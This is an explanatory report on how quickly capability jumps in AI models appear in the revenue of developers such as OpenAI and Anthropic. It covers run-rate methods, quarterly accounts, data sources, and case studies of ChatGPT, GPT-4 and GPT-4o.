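# How quickly capability jumps appear in AI developer revenue

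## What links a new AI model to its developer's revenue?

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. The two largest that do little else are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both release new models several times a year, and few companies have grown as fast. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at an annual rate of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion in August 2026.

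Better models presumably explain a good part of that growth, but it is much less clear how soon a better model brings in more money. A customer has to hear of the model, try it, pay for it and find more work for it, and those steps can take minutes or more than a year. Two terms help to keep the causes apart. A capability jump is a release that does tasks which earlier models could not do reliably. Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to more users and uses, and it can raise revenue for years without any new model at all. (So can a lower price or a better app.)

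### How the money comes in

Much of what outsiders know about a developer's sales comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before listing its shares. Anthropic earns most of its income by charging for usage. Customers' software calls the model through an API, an interface between programs, and Anthropic charges for each token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, that the model reads or writes. Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), citing an earlier, confidential copy of the prospectus, that these fees made up about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the share was still roughly 80 per cent in the first half of 2026, when total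 revenue reached $16.3 billion.

Metered revenue responds almost immediately to changes in usage. If a customer sends twice as many tokens on Tuesday as on Monday, at the same price, the developer earns twice as much from that customer on Tuesday. Revenue can also fall quickly. Kahn reported that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Subscription revenue responds more slowly to a new model. A person who pays a fixed monthly fee for ChatGPT or Claude pays the same after a model improves, however much more they use it, unless they move to a more expensive plan. Any extra revenue has to come from new subscribers, upgrades, or people who would otherwise have cancelled. Subscriptions brought Anthropic only $789 million in 2025. OpenAI, by contrast, told Bloomberg in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according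 to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. That split is two years old and may well have changed, but if it still roughly holds, the same improvement in a model should show up sooner in Anthropic's revenue than in OpenAI's.

Large companies often want a negotiated contract. Anthropic has been steering them towards multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, with a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales that it had not yet booked as revenue. A better model can increase the minimum spend only when the two sides sign or renew a contract. Even then, the revenue may come later, because customers' use affects when Anthropic books it, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

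Developers also sell through cloud providers, under any of these billing methods. Amazon and Google offer Claude alongside their own services and collect the payment. Their share of Anthropic's sales grew from 11 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025, and Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Buying through a cloud provider probably shortens the delay for large customers, who already have an account and an approved supplier. Cloud sales also distort comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic books the full price as revenue and treats the provider's cut as a cost, whereas OpenAI books only what the provider passes on.

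| Channel | What the customer pays for | When revenue can first move |
|---|---|---|
| API | Each token | The same day |
| Subscription | A fixed monthly fee | At sign-up, or at the next monthly bill |
| Company contract | An agreed minimum spend, often at a discount | At signing or renewal |
| Cloud provider | Usually tokens, on the provider's bill | The day the provider offers the model |

These are the earliest possible times. Most customers test a model before they trust it with anything that matters.

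### Four dates that people confuse

A claim that a model "took six months to make money" depends on which of four possible dates the count starts from.

1. The internal date, when the capability first exists inside the company.
2. The announcement date, when the company tells the public about the model.
3. The availability date, when ordinary customers can buy access.
4. The response date, when revenue growth changes because of the model.

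The revenue lag is the time from the availability date to the response date.

Developers rarely publish the internal date, but their own staff use models heavily. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and running Claude internally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. None of that internal work earns revenue directly, so the revenue lag understates the time between a capability and the revenue it brings. If a company tests a model for four months before selling it, and revenue growth picks up two months after the model goes on sale, the revenue lag is two months, but revenue is six months behind the capability.

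Announcement dates are a poor starting point for measuring the lag because a company can announce a model that few people have access to. Availability dates can also be ambiguous because developers often release models in stages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's o1-preview under 12 September 2024 and the full o1 under 17 December. With the same revenue figures, counting from the preview gives a lag three months longer than counting from the full model.

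The response date is the hardest to fix. Revenue at these companies was already rising, so a rise after a release is evidence of a response only if it departs from the path revenue would have taken without the release. Suppose a developer's revenue grows by 10 per cent a month. If that rate continues after the launch, the model has had no visible effect, although growth might otherwise have slowed, which nobody can observe. If growth rises to 15 per cent in the third month and nothing else has changed, the lag is about two months. The kind of figure also matters, because press reports mostly give a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year, while company accounts give recognised revenue for a whole past quarter or year.

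### One imagined release

Suppose that a developer puts a clearly better model on sale on 1 March, at the old price per token.

Some existing API customers switch to a new model on its first day, often by changing the model name in one line of code. The switch alone adds nothing to the developer's revenue. A firm that used a billion tokens in February at $10 per million paid $10,000, and it pays the same in March for a billion tokens from the better model at that price. Revenue rises only if the firm uses more tokens, pays a higher price, or moves work over from a rival. A better model can prompt any of these. For example, if it can finish jobs that the old model left incomplete, the firm will use it for more jobs and longer ones.

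A lower price can also reduce the developer's revenue. If the new model had cost 20 per cent less, the firm would have had to use 1.25 billion tokens to keep its bill the same. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that contract discounts and the price cuts that came with new model versions took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. A release can therefore succeed with customers and still add little revenue for a while.

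During March, people subscribe after reading about the model or seeing a colleague use it. They sign up over days and weeks, and some cancel after the first bill.

Software firms come next. A firm notices that the model can now do something its customers would pay for, such as checking invoices against contracts, and builds a product around it. Designing and testing the product takes perhaps two or three months. The model's developer earns little during that time and much more once the firm's customers start using the product, because every invoice they check uses tokens. A single buyer can noticeably change the developer's total revenue. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

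Large companies are usually the last customers to start spending. A bank that wants to use a new model may need a security review, a legal opinion, a budget and a trial in one department before it gives ten thousand employees access. If the model is released in March, the trial starts in June and the wider rollout begins the following January, most of the bank's spending arrives ten months or more after the release. By then the developer has probably released a newer model, and the bank may well be paying for that instead. The revenue could be counted as a late effect of the March model or an early effect of its successor, and the choice is partly a matter of accounting.

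All of this assumes that the developer has enough computing capacity to meet demand. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing capacity, so some demand for a new model may go unmet until the company adds hardware.

The March release therefore affects revenue at several different lags. The first response might come within days and the largest part within months, while some might take more than a year. An estimate of the revenue lag means little unless readers know whether it refers to the first visible change or to most of the added revenue.

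### How to measure capability

To ask whether revenue follows capability, one needs a measure of capability that does not itself depend on sales. Two are in common use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into a single score, so models released years apart can be compared even though they were not all run on the same tests. Epoch AI gives 126 to OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, 143 to o1, 150 to GPT-5 of August 2025 and 162 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026. Differences between scores are meaningful, but ratios are not, so a score of 150 does not mean a model is 25 per cent better than one at 120. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for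 models without such training. The scores are estimates with a margin of a few points either way, so the ranges for models with similar scores often overlap.

The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a stated level, usually 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself runs. A buyer who needs greater reliability would look at a stricter level, such as 80 per cent, where the horizon is shorter. Of the two measures, the time horizon is closer to what businesses pay for, since it refers to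 whole pieces of work.

Capability scores do not measure commercial value. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That is the same as GPT-5, released more than three months earlier, and three points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous week. Yet in discussing the surge of 2026, You and Bye think that coding agents (systems that write, run and correct code over many steps) may have reached a critical threshold around the time Opus 4.5 was released. Customers may care a great deal about one skill that barely changes an average over many tests.

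### Two views of what revenue records

On one view, revenue responds to new capability within months. Each substantial improvement makes new kinds of work possible, customers quickly find those uses, and a new wave of adoption adds to the earlier ones. If so, revenue growth should speed up soon after important releases and slow when releases are minor.

The rival view is that revenue grows mostly because companies are slowly integrating older capabilities. They are still working out what to do with models they have had for a year or two, and this year's sales result more from finished pilots and trained staff than from the latest launch. If so, growth should depend little on release dates and should continue for some time even if models stopped improving.

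Few people hold either view in its pure form. You and Bye think that both progress and diffusion have mattered over the past four years, and that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving. They leave open whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of diffusion or whether the market for frontier AI as a whole fills up.

Headline figures cannot show whether a new model caused a rise in revenue. Anthropic's net revenue retention, the amount that last year's customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent then, was about 900 per cent in September 2026. Customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900, as The Indian Express explained in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. They may have spent more because the models could do more, or they may equally have been extending to the whole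 company what one team had already tried. Anthropic also released five versions of Claude Opus between November 2025 and July 2026, six to eleven weeks apart, so a slow response to one version looks much like a quick response to the next. Telling the two apart requires a statistical comparison over many releases, and even that has few data points.

The lag between a capability jump and the resulting revenue matters to people who forecast when AI will transform the economy. Revenue is evidence, beyond test results, of how useful models have become, and it helps pay for the computing power behind the next ones. If the lag is a few months, today's revenue is a fair guide to how useful today's models are, but if it is a year or more, the models may be much more useful than revenue suggests.

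## How precisely can the lag be measured?

Measuring the revenue lag requires finding the date when revenue growth changed, but no frontier developer publishes daily or weekly sales. Outsiders mostly use run rates, which appear every month or two, and since October 2026 they have also had Anthropic's quarterly accounts. Both average revenue over several weeks and come out some time after the money came in. A two-week lag therefore looks the same as no lag in nearly all of the published data.

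### How developers compute a run rate

OpenAI annualizes its revenue by multiplying the total from a recent four-week period by 13, according to The Information, which describes Anthropic's approach as similar. A person familiar with Anthropic's method told Reuters Breakingviews that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two (quoted in Willison 2026).

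Four-week periods avoid the distortion caused by months of different lengths. If a company sells $100 million a day, it earns $2.8 billion in February and $3.1 billion in March. Multiplying each month's revenue by 12 would suggest growth of 11 per cent, even though daily sales had not changed. Four-week periods also always contain the same number of weekends, when businesses presumably use the models less.

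The 28-day window still blurs sudden changes. Suppose a company's daily sales double overnight and stay at the new level. A week later, the window contains 21 days at the old level and 7 at the new one, so the run rate has risen by only 25 per cent. It has risen by 50 per cent after two weeks and doubled after four. Multiplying by 13 also magnifies one-off sales. A single order of $100 million adds $1.3 billion to the run rate for four weeks and then drops out.

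### When the figures become public

Companies announce some run rates themselves, often alongside other good news. Willison collected several of Anthropic's statements. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic announced a larger partnership with Google and Broadcom and said its run rate was above $30 billion. In late May, it announced a funding round and wrote that its run rate had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month". Anthropic did not give an exact date for either crossing, so it may have passed $30 billion days or weeks before 6 April, and it could have passed $47 billion at almost any time in May.

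Other run rates become public through leaks, as when an unnamed source revealed on 17 August that Anthropic's had exceeded $65 billion at the end of July, according to Cyprus Mail's *anthropic revenue run rate tops 65 billion source says* (2026). Plotting the figure at 17 August places it more than two weeks late, and could credit a model released on 1 August with revenue that came in before its release. If Anthropic used its 28-day formula, most of that run rate came from sales between 4 and 31 July, so those sales were about a month old on average when the figure became public.

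Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission give clearer dates. Anthropic's run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October was public by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Recognised revenue takes longer to appear. Anthropic gave prospective investors its third-quarter revenue at an event on 14 October, and attendees passed the number to the press, as Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* reported. The accounts followed on 2 November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and listed American companies have to publish accounts every quarter, so more will follow.

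The 2026 leaks were accurate where they can be checked against the accounts. Attendees reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter, and the filing gave $16.96 billion. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported $4.8 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $4.73 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market researcher's profile of the company. Both errors are below 2 per cent. But the company was about to sell shares, and older leaks may have been less accurate.

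### How quarterly totals smear a jump

Companies report revenue in three-month totals, which can make a sudden change look gradual. This would happen if a new model doubled a developer's sales overnight in mid-February, from $100 million to $200 million a month.

| Quarter | Monthly revenue ($ million) | Quarterly total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| October to December | 100, 100, 100 | 300 |
| January to March | 100, 150, 200 | 450 |
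| April to June | 200, 200, 200 | 600 |

If a developer's daily revenue doubles on one day halfway through a quarter and is otherwise flat, its quarterly revenue grows by 50 per cent and then by another 33 per cent. The accounts show the one-day jump as half a year of strong growth.

The totals would be the same if revenue had climbed steadily from a rate of $100 million a month on 1 January to $200 million on 31 March. In that case growth would have started six weeks before the model went on sale, and the model could not have caused it. Dating the change from the totals therefore requires already knowing its shape. If revenue doubled in a single day, a first-quarter total of $450 million means that it doubled in mid-February, whereas $500 million would mean 1 February and $400 million would mean 1 March.

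### What two readings can date

The time between reports limits how precisely the lag can be measured from run rates. Suppose a developer reports a run rate of $10 billion and, eight weeks later, one of $12 billion. Revenue may have risen steadily, or all at once in the first week or the last. If a model went on sale on the day of the first report, its lag could be anything from zero to eight weeks.

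Real reports are often about that far apart. Silicon UK carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's run rate was $2 billion around the end of March 2025 and $3 billion at the end of May. The increase could have come at any point in those two months, and "around the end of March" makes the start date uncertain by a week or so.

More readings help if they are accurate. Suppose a run rate rises by $100 million a week before a model takes effect and $300 million a week afterwards, and four reports appear eight weeks apart.

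| Week | Run rate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 12.6 |
| 24 | 15.0 |

Drawing one straight line through the first two points and another through the last two puts the change in growth at week 11, where the lines cross. If the week-16 figure is wrong by $0.4 billion, or about 3 per cent, they cross near week 7 or week 14 instead. Errors of that size can easily arise when companies and reporters round their numbers or write "more than $65 billion". Without exact figures and the assumption of two straight lines, one can say only that growth changed between week 8 and week 16.

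### Run rate against recognised revenue

Anthropic recognised $16.96 billion in revenue from July to September 2026, or $67.8 billion annualised, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. NDTV Profit reported that the company's stated run rate on 30 September was about $71 billion. That is about 5 per cent higher than the annualised revenue, but the difference does not mean Anthropic exaggerated its run rate.

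Most of the gap between the two figures comes from growth between the dates they describe. The quarterly average centres on mid-August, and the figure for the last 28 days of September centres on mid-September. The run rate rose from about $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September, or between 4 and 5 per cent a month.

Smearing did occur in the same quarter. Recognised revenue was 47 per cent higher than in the second quarter, but the run rate rose by only about 9 per cent between the end of July and the end of September. Much of the growth in the third-quarter accounts therefore happened before August.

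When run rates and quarterly revenue are combined to estimate sales in a single month, a small difference in definitions can shift the apparent response by a month. Suppose sales ran at $65 billion a year throughout July and $71 billion throughout September. Those months brought in about $5.4 billion and $5.9 billion, which leaves about $5.4 billion of the quarter's revenue for August. That is again a rate of about $65 billion a year, so growth would have stalled in August and resumed in September. But if recognised revenue was just 2 per cent lower than the sales that went into the run rate, perhaps because of refunds or the timing of contract revenue, August's run rate would be about $69 billion, and most of the growth would have come in August.

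### Gross and net sales

Sales through cloud providers raise a separate problem, because Anthropic books them gross (the full price) and OpenAI books them net (after the provider's cut). If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $16, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $84, so the same sale looks 19 per cent larger at Anthropic.

The effect on Anthropic's total has grown. By Reuters' calculation, Anthropic paid $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, about 8 per cent of its revenue. In the first half of 2026, its fees to cloud providers and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That increase alone was about 17 per cent of the half-year's revenue. The share of sales going through cloud providers hardly changed, so either the providers' fees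 rose or other partners took more. A comparison with OpenAI that ignores the fees overstates Anthropic's lead or understates its deficit.

The choice of method matters much less for timing within one company. If fees always took the same share of revenue, gross and net revenue would grow at the same rate, and any change in growth would appear in both on the same day. Anthropic's fees have taken a growing share, but the shift from 8 to 17 per cent would raise gross revenue by only about 11 per cent relative to net revenue. An increase of that size, spread over many months, would be hard to mistake for the effect of a release.

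Gross booking even has an advantage for this purpose. If a customer moves from Anthropic's own API to a cloud provider and pays the same price, gross revenue stays the same but net revenue falls. An outsider looking at net revenue might wrongly conclude that demand had fallen too.

### Epoch AI's database

Researchers who want a longer series can use the AI Companies database from Epoch AI. It combines figures from company statements with those reported by outlets such as Bloomberg, Reuters and The Information, and converts them all to annualised revenue. Epoch AI warns that the press figures may be wrong in timing or amount.

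In a study of revenue in 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI gave each report's date a margin of about two weeks either way and each amount a margin of 30 per cent, both meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. It then drew 1,000 random versions of the data within these margins, estimated monthly revenue from each, and used the spread of the results as its range of uncertainty.

Some gaps between reports were long. Epoch AI found no revenue reports for Anthropic between October 2023, when its run rate was $100 million, and January 2025, when it was $875 million. It therefore sampled many possible paths, some with most of the growth early in the gap and some with most of it late. Anthropic released both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet during those 15 months, and these reports cannot show how much revenue either model added or when.

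If each reported revenue figure could be wrong by 30 per cent, the measured growth between two reports could be wrong by roughly 40 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, after each company passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. At those rates, Anthropic needed about eight weeks to grow by 40 per cent and OpenAI about fourteen. Over a shorter period, the possible error would be larger than the growth. The 30 per cent margin is probably too cautious for Anthropic in 2026, given how accurate the recent leaks were.

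Epoch AI's fitted curves are even less suitable for measuring the lag than the reports they are based on. Most of the curves are exponential, which assumes a constant growth rate, so they average out any response to a new model. For 2023, Epoch AI did allow OpenAI's revenue to jump in February, when paid ChatGPT subscriptions began, but it assumed that date in advance.

Epoch AI later searched Anthropic's data for a change in growth and found a possible slowdown in July 2025, to about sevenfold a year. A model with a slowdown fitted the data better than a steady trend by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1, which Epoch AI called weak evidence. If a lasting change of that size is barely detectable, the effect of an ordinary release probably isn't detectable.

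### Faster but narrower data

Other measures of demand come out sooner but cover less of it. Token counts are the fastest. Routing platforms such as OpenRouter, which sell many companies' models through one account, publish weekly rankings. These rankings cover only customers who buy through the platform and leave out subscriptions.

Tokens also differ greatly in price. Sacra lists $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1, so a billion output tokens bring in $10,000 with Sonnet and $50,000 with Fable. Sacra notes that OpenRouter cautions that token volume does not translate directly into spending.

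Market researchers' app-store estimates can also appear within days, but they cover only downloads and purchases made on phones and miss people who subscribe on a website. Card-spending panels, which track a sample of people's card payments, usually take longer to reach analysts. They can include subscriptions bought anywhere and some purchases by small firms, but they miss invoices and cloud bills. Either source would miss most of Anthropic's business, because most of its revenue comes from usage fees, but both should cover more of OpenAI's.

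None of these sources gives a reliable estimate of the amount of revenue. Epoch AI used app data, web traffic and visits to developer documentation to estimate Google's sales of its Gemini models. It allowed for revenue per user or visit up to five times higher or lower than at OpenAI and Anthropic. A constant error of that kind would not alter the date when growth changed, so the data may still be useful for timing.

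The table below gives rough estimates of the shortest lag that each source could distinguish from an immediate response. The estimates depend mainly on the gap between readings and assume that the response is large enough to stand out from ordinary growth.

| Source | Delay before publication | Coverage | Shortest detectable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly token counts | Days | API use on one platform | About 1 week, for usage only |
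| App-store estimates | Days | Purchases on phones | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Card-spending panels | Probably 1 week or more | Payments by card | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Monthly run rates with exact dates | About 10 days | The whole company | 1 to 2 months |
| Leaked run rates two months apart | 2 weeks or more | The whole company | 2 to 3 months |
| Quarterly accounts | About 5 weeks | The whole company | About 3 months |
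| Press reports from 2023 and 2024 | Varies | The whole company | Often 6 months or more |

The last row matters most for the earliest releases. OpenAI began selling GPT-4 in March 2023, but Epoch AI's list has no dated run rate for OpenAI between "start of 2023" and 29 August 2023.

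## How fast did revenue follow ChatGPT and GPT-4?

OpenAI sold language models for more than two years before they earned it much money. It opened its API to outside developers in 2020 with GPT-3, which You and Bye call a niche product that brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 was reportedly $28 million, including the first month after ChatGPT's release in November. By December 2023, the company was earning $28 million about every six days.

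### The dated reports

ChatGPT was free at first. On 1 February 2023 OpenAI added a $20 monthly subscription, ChatGPT Plus. Subscribers got access at busy times, faster answers and early use of new features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023). OpenAI released a better model, GPT-4, six weeks later, on 14 March. In November, users still had to subscribe to get GPT-4 in ChatGPT, as MSPoweruser reported.

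The earliest revenue figure for 2023 is calculated from a later one. Ma (2024), in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI earned $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700 per cent since the start of 2023. That is an 18-fold increase, so the company was earning about $17 million a month at the start of 2023, or $200 million a year. "Start" might mean January, before anyone could subscribe to ChatGPT, or a month or two later.

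The Information reported in *OpenAI's Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT* (2023) that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual pace of hundreds of millions of dollars "just weeks" after the paid version of ChatGPT went on sale. In late August, it reported an annual pace of more than $1 billion, or over $80 million a month, in *OpenAI Passes $1 Billion Revenue Pace as Big Companies Boost AI Spending* (2023). Reuters noted that OpenAI had earlier projected only $200 million for the year. By mid-October, the annual pace was $1.3 billion.

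For December, The Information reported $1.6 billion and the Financial Times reported $2 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI hits $2 billion revenue milestone* (2024) gave both figures. The Financial Times article, which The Irish Times (2024) carried, defined the run rate as the previous month's revenue multiplied by 12. The Information and the Financial Times may have used different months or methods.

Revenue grew by about 19 per cent a month between late August and mid-October 2023. If it reached $2 billion at the end of December, it kept growing at that pace, but if it reached only $1.6 billion, growth had slowed to about 9 per cent a month. The higher figure is probably more accurate, since OpenAI's finance chief also gave $2 billion for 2023 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026).

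### Interface, paywall or model?

Within four months, OpenAI introduced a chat interface (ChatGPT), a consumer subscription, and a much better model (GPT-4). Each could have raised revenue, and the revenue reports are too far apart in time to separate the three effects by date alone.

Most of what ChatGPT could do had already been on sale for eight months when it launched, with little effect on revenue. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, to March 2022 and gives it an ECI score of 118.6, about 7 points below GPT-4, though it warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Developers could buy GPT-3.5 through the API during those eight months, yet OpenAI earned no more than $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT's version was not exactly the same model, because OpenAI had trained it further for conversation.

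The lag for GPT-3.5 therefore depends heavily on the starting date. Revenue took off ten or eleven months after the model went on sale to developers, but only weeks after the public could pay for it. The delay was mostly because there was no product that ordinary people wanted to use.

Subscriptions then brought in most of the money. ChatGPT earned $700 million of about $1 billion in total revenue in 2023, according to New York Times figures that Willison (2024) quoted. At $20 a month, $700 million is 35 million monthly payments, or an average of roughly 3 million subscribers between February and December. This estimate is rough because some customers bought through app stores or on business plans.

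The other $300 million or so came from businesses that used OpenAI's technology, and it was more than ten times OpenAI's entire revenue in 2022. Businesses could already pay for that technology before subscriptions began, so subscriptions cannot explain the increase. GPT-4 might explain it, and so might the publicity around ChatGPT, which gave software companies a reason to try the API.

GPT-4's effect on subscriptions is harder to establish because OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people subscribed to get it. Monthly revenue rose from perhaps $17 million at the start of the year to over $80 million in August, and most of that increase came after GPT-4's release. But people were already signing up for Plus before then, and presumably many would have kept doing so without it. There is no dated run rate between the start of the year and 29 August, so GPT-4's revenue lag could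 be anything from zero to five and a half months.

Subscriptions could also respond to something other than a smarter model, as they did in November 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo and a tool that let subscribers build their own chatbots at its first developer conference. A week later, on 14 November, it stopped accepting new subscribers because usage had exceeded its capacity, Quartz reported. Epoch AI scores the first GPT-4 Turbo at 126.0 and the original GPT-4 at 126.2, so the surge in usage followed a release with no measurable gain on the index. The subscription already included an image generator and a tool for running code, according to The Decoder (2023), and buyers may have wanted those as much as the model.

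Ariel (2023) estimates in *ChatGPT Unpaused Paid Subscriptions and Revenue Is at an All-Time High*, written for the app-analytics firm Appfigures, that mobile revenue stopped growing as soon as sign-ups closed, then fell sharply as existing subscribers cancelled. Sign-ups reopened on 13 December, and the app had its highest daily revenue to that point, $297,000 after store fees. Subscription revenue can respond on the same day when the product and the demand already exist.

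The evidence suggests that the chat product and the paywall started the rise in revenue and that GPT-4 made it larger, but nobody can work out how much larger from publicly available figures.

### Eighteen months of sales from one level of capability

The period after GPT-4's release is close to a natural experiment. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. If revenue growth depended on recent capability jumps, OpenAI's growth should have slowed as the months passed without one.

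Growth slowed but remained very fast. The run rates and scores below come from Epoch AI, except the December run rate, which is the higher of the two reported figures.

| Date | OpenAI's run rate ($ billion) | OpenAI's best ECI score | Best score from any developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2023 | 1.0 | 126.2 | 126.2 |
| End of December 2023 | 2.0 | 126.2 | 126.2 |
| 12 June 2024 | 3.4 | 128.8 | 128.8 |
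| 12 September 2024, before o1-preview | 4.0 | 129.1 | 130.0 |

OpenAI's revenue doubled in the eight and a half months to September 2024, while its best score rose by about 3 points. That rise in score is smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, which Epoch AI puts between 121 and 130. Reasoning models cannot have contributed to the $4 billion figure, because it was reported on the day OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview.

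According to Friar's figures, revenue tripled in 2024, from $2 billion to $6 billion. The last $2 billion of that increase came after o1-preview was released in September, so the full year is a weaker test of how fast revenue followed ChatGPT and GPT-4 than the months before September.

The doubling gives a rough estimate of how long the revenue from one capability jump takes to arrive. If everything OpenAI earned in September 2024 came from capability of about GPT-4's level, half of that revenue was added more than nine months after GPT-4's release. Revenue was also still growing. It may have started to rise within days of the release, but most of the increase took far longer.

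Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue data fit a growth rate that changed once, at the end of 2023, better than a single steady rate. Revenue grew 13.8-fold a year from March 2023 until the change (90 per cent interval 9.5 to 20) and 3.2-fold a year afterwards, or about 24 per cent and then 10 per cent a month. According to You and Bye, the burst after ChatGPT and GPT-4 is a precedent for the later surge from coding agents. The break is tentative evidence, though, because it rests on few reports and revenue was almost nothing when the fast period began.

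After the break, revenue grew without obvious jumps at individual releases. Epoch AI calculates that a constant growth rate explains 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of OpenAI's revenue since it first reached $1 billion. But the fit would be almost as close if a release had added only a few per cent to revenue.

Diffusion is the natural explanation for revenue growth during a capability plateau, and there are direct signs of it. According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that 92 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used the company's products in November 2023, up from 82 per cent in August. Some of these companies may have had only a handful of employees with accounts. But with so few of them left to sign up, most further growth from the group had to come from more employees using the products, and using them for more tasks.

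### Other explanations for 2024

Price cuts can explain only a limited part of the growth. Cheaper tokens may have led developers to use far more of them, but a monthly ChatGPT subscription cost $20 in September 2024, the same as at its launch. According to Ma, OpenAI expected to earn $2.7 billion from ChatGPT in 2024 and $1 billion from the rest of its business. On those figures, subscriptions supplied about three-quarters of the revenue added since 2023.

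Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and paid OpenAI a share. The Irish Times reported that Azure had 18,000 customers for the models by October 2023. Any payments from those sales are included in the $1 billion of other business, so the same arithmetic limits how much they could have added to OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft kept the rest of what its customers spent, so OpenAI's accounts understate total spending on GPT-4, which may have grown faster or slower than OpenAI's share.

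New features are a more serious rival explanation for subscription growth. The ECI does not measure whether ChatGPT can speak, draw or remember a file, and subscribers may care about those abilities more than benchmark scores. In April 2024, OpenAI also made the free product easier to try by letting people use ChatGPT without an account. Monthly users rose from 100 million in March to 350 million in June, according to New York Times figures in Axios' *Why OpenAI burns through billions* (2024). The March number looks too low, since Altman had already claimed 100 million weekly users the previous November. But even a smaller rise would have given OpenAI many more potential subscribers without any improvement in the model.

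Friar proposes a different driver, computing power. She writes that OpenAI's revenue has directly tracked its available capacity, which tripled from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024. If capacity was the limit, some of the 2024 growth came from demand for GPT-4 that OpenAI couldn't serve earlier. The sign-up freeze is evidence that demand exceeded capacity at least once. But companies also buy computing power because they expect sales, so we can't tell from the correlation which one drove the other.

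None of these alternatives supports the idea that revenue growth needs regular capability jumps. Features, free access, Microsoft's sales force and extra hardware all helped sell models of roughly the same ability to more people or for more uses. The plateau is good evidence that selling similar models more widely can double a developer's revenue in under a year. It is much weaker evidence that diffusion would have continued at that pace for several more years, because the plateau ended.

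### GPT-4o on phones

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and app data are available for individual days. The model scored 128.8, only 1.2 points above April's version of GPT-4 Turbo, but it was faster and drew a lot of attention. OpenAI had promised it to free users, which should have given people less reason to subscribe, but only subscribers got it at first in the phone app.

Appfigures estimated in *GPT-4o Leads ChatGPT to Biggest Spike in App Revenue Ever!* (2024) that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22 per cent on the day GPT-4o was announced and reached nearly $900,000 the next day, compared with an average of $491,000 earlier in May. In *GPT-4o Reversed the Trend for OpenAI and Delivered Its Biggest Month*, Ariel (2024) estimated revenue for the whole of May at $20.3 million, up $5.8 million, or 40 per cent, from April.

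Revenue stayed higher after launch week. Appfigures estimated that week's revenue at $4.2 million. Subtracting that and a daily average of $491,000 for 1 to 12 May from the month's total leaves about $730,000 a day for the second half of May, nearly 50 per cent above the early-May average. Revenue had also grown before the launch. By the same estimates, an average day in early May brought in 65 per cent more than the record day of the previous December.

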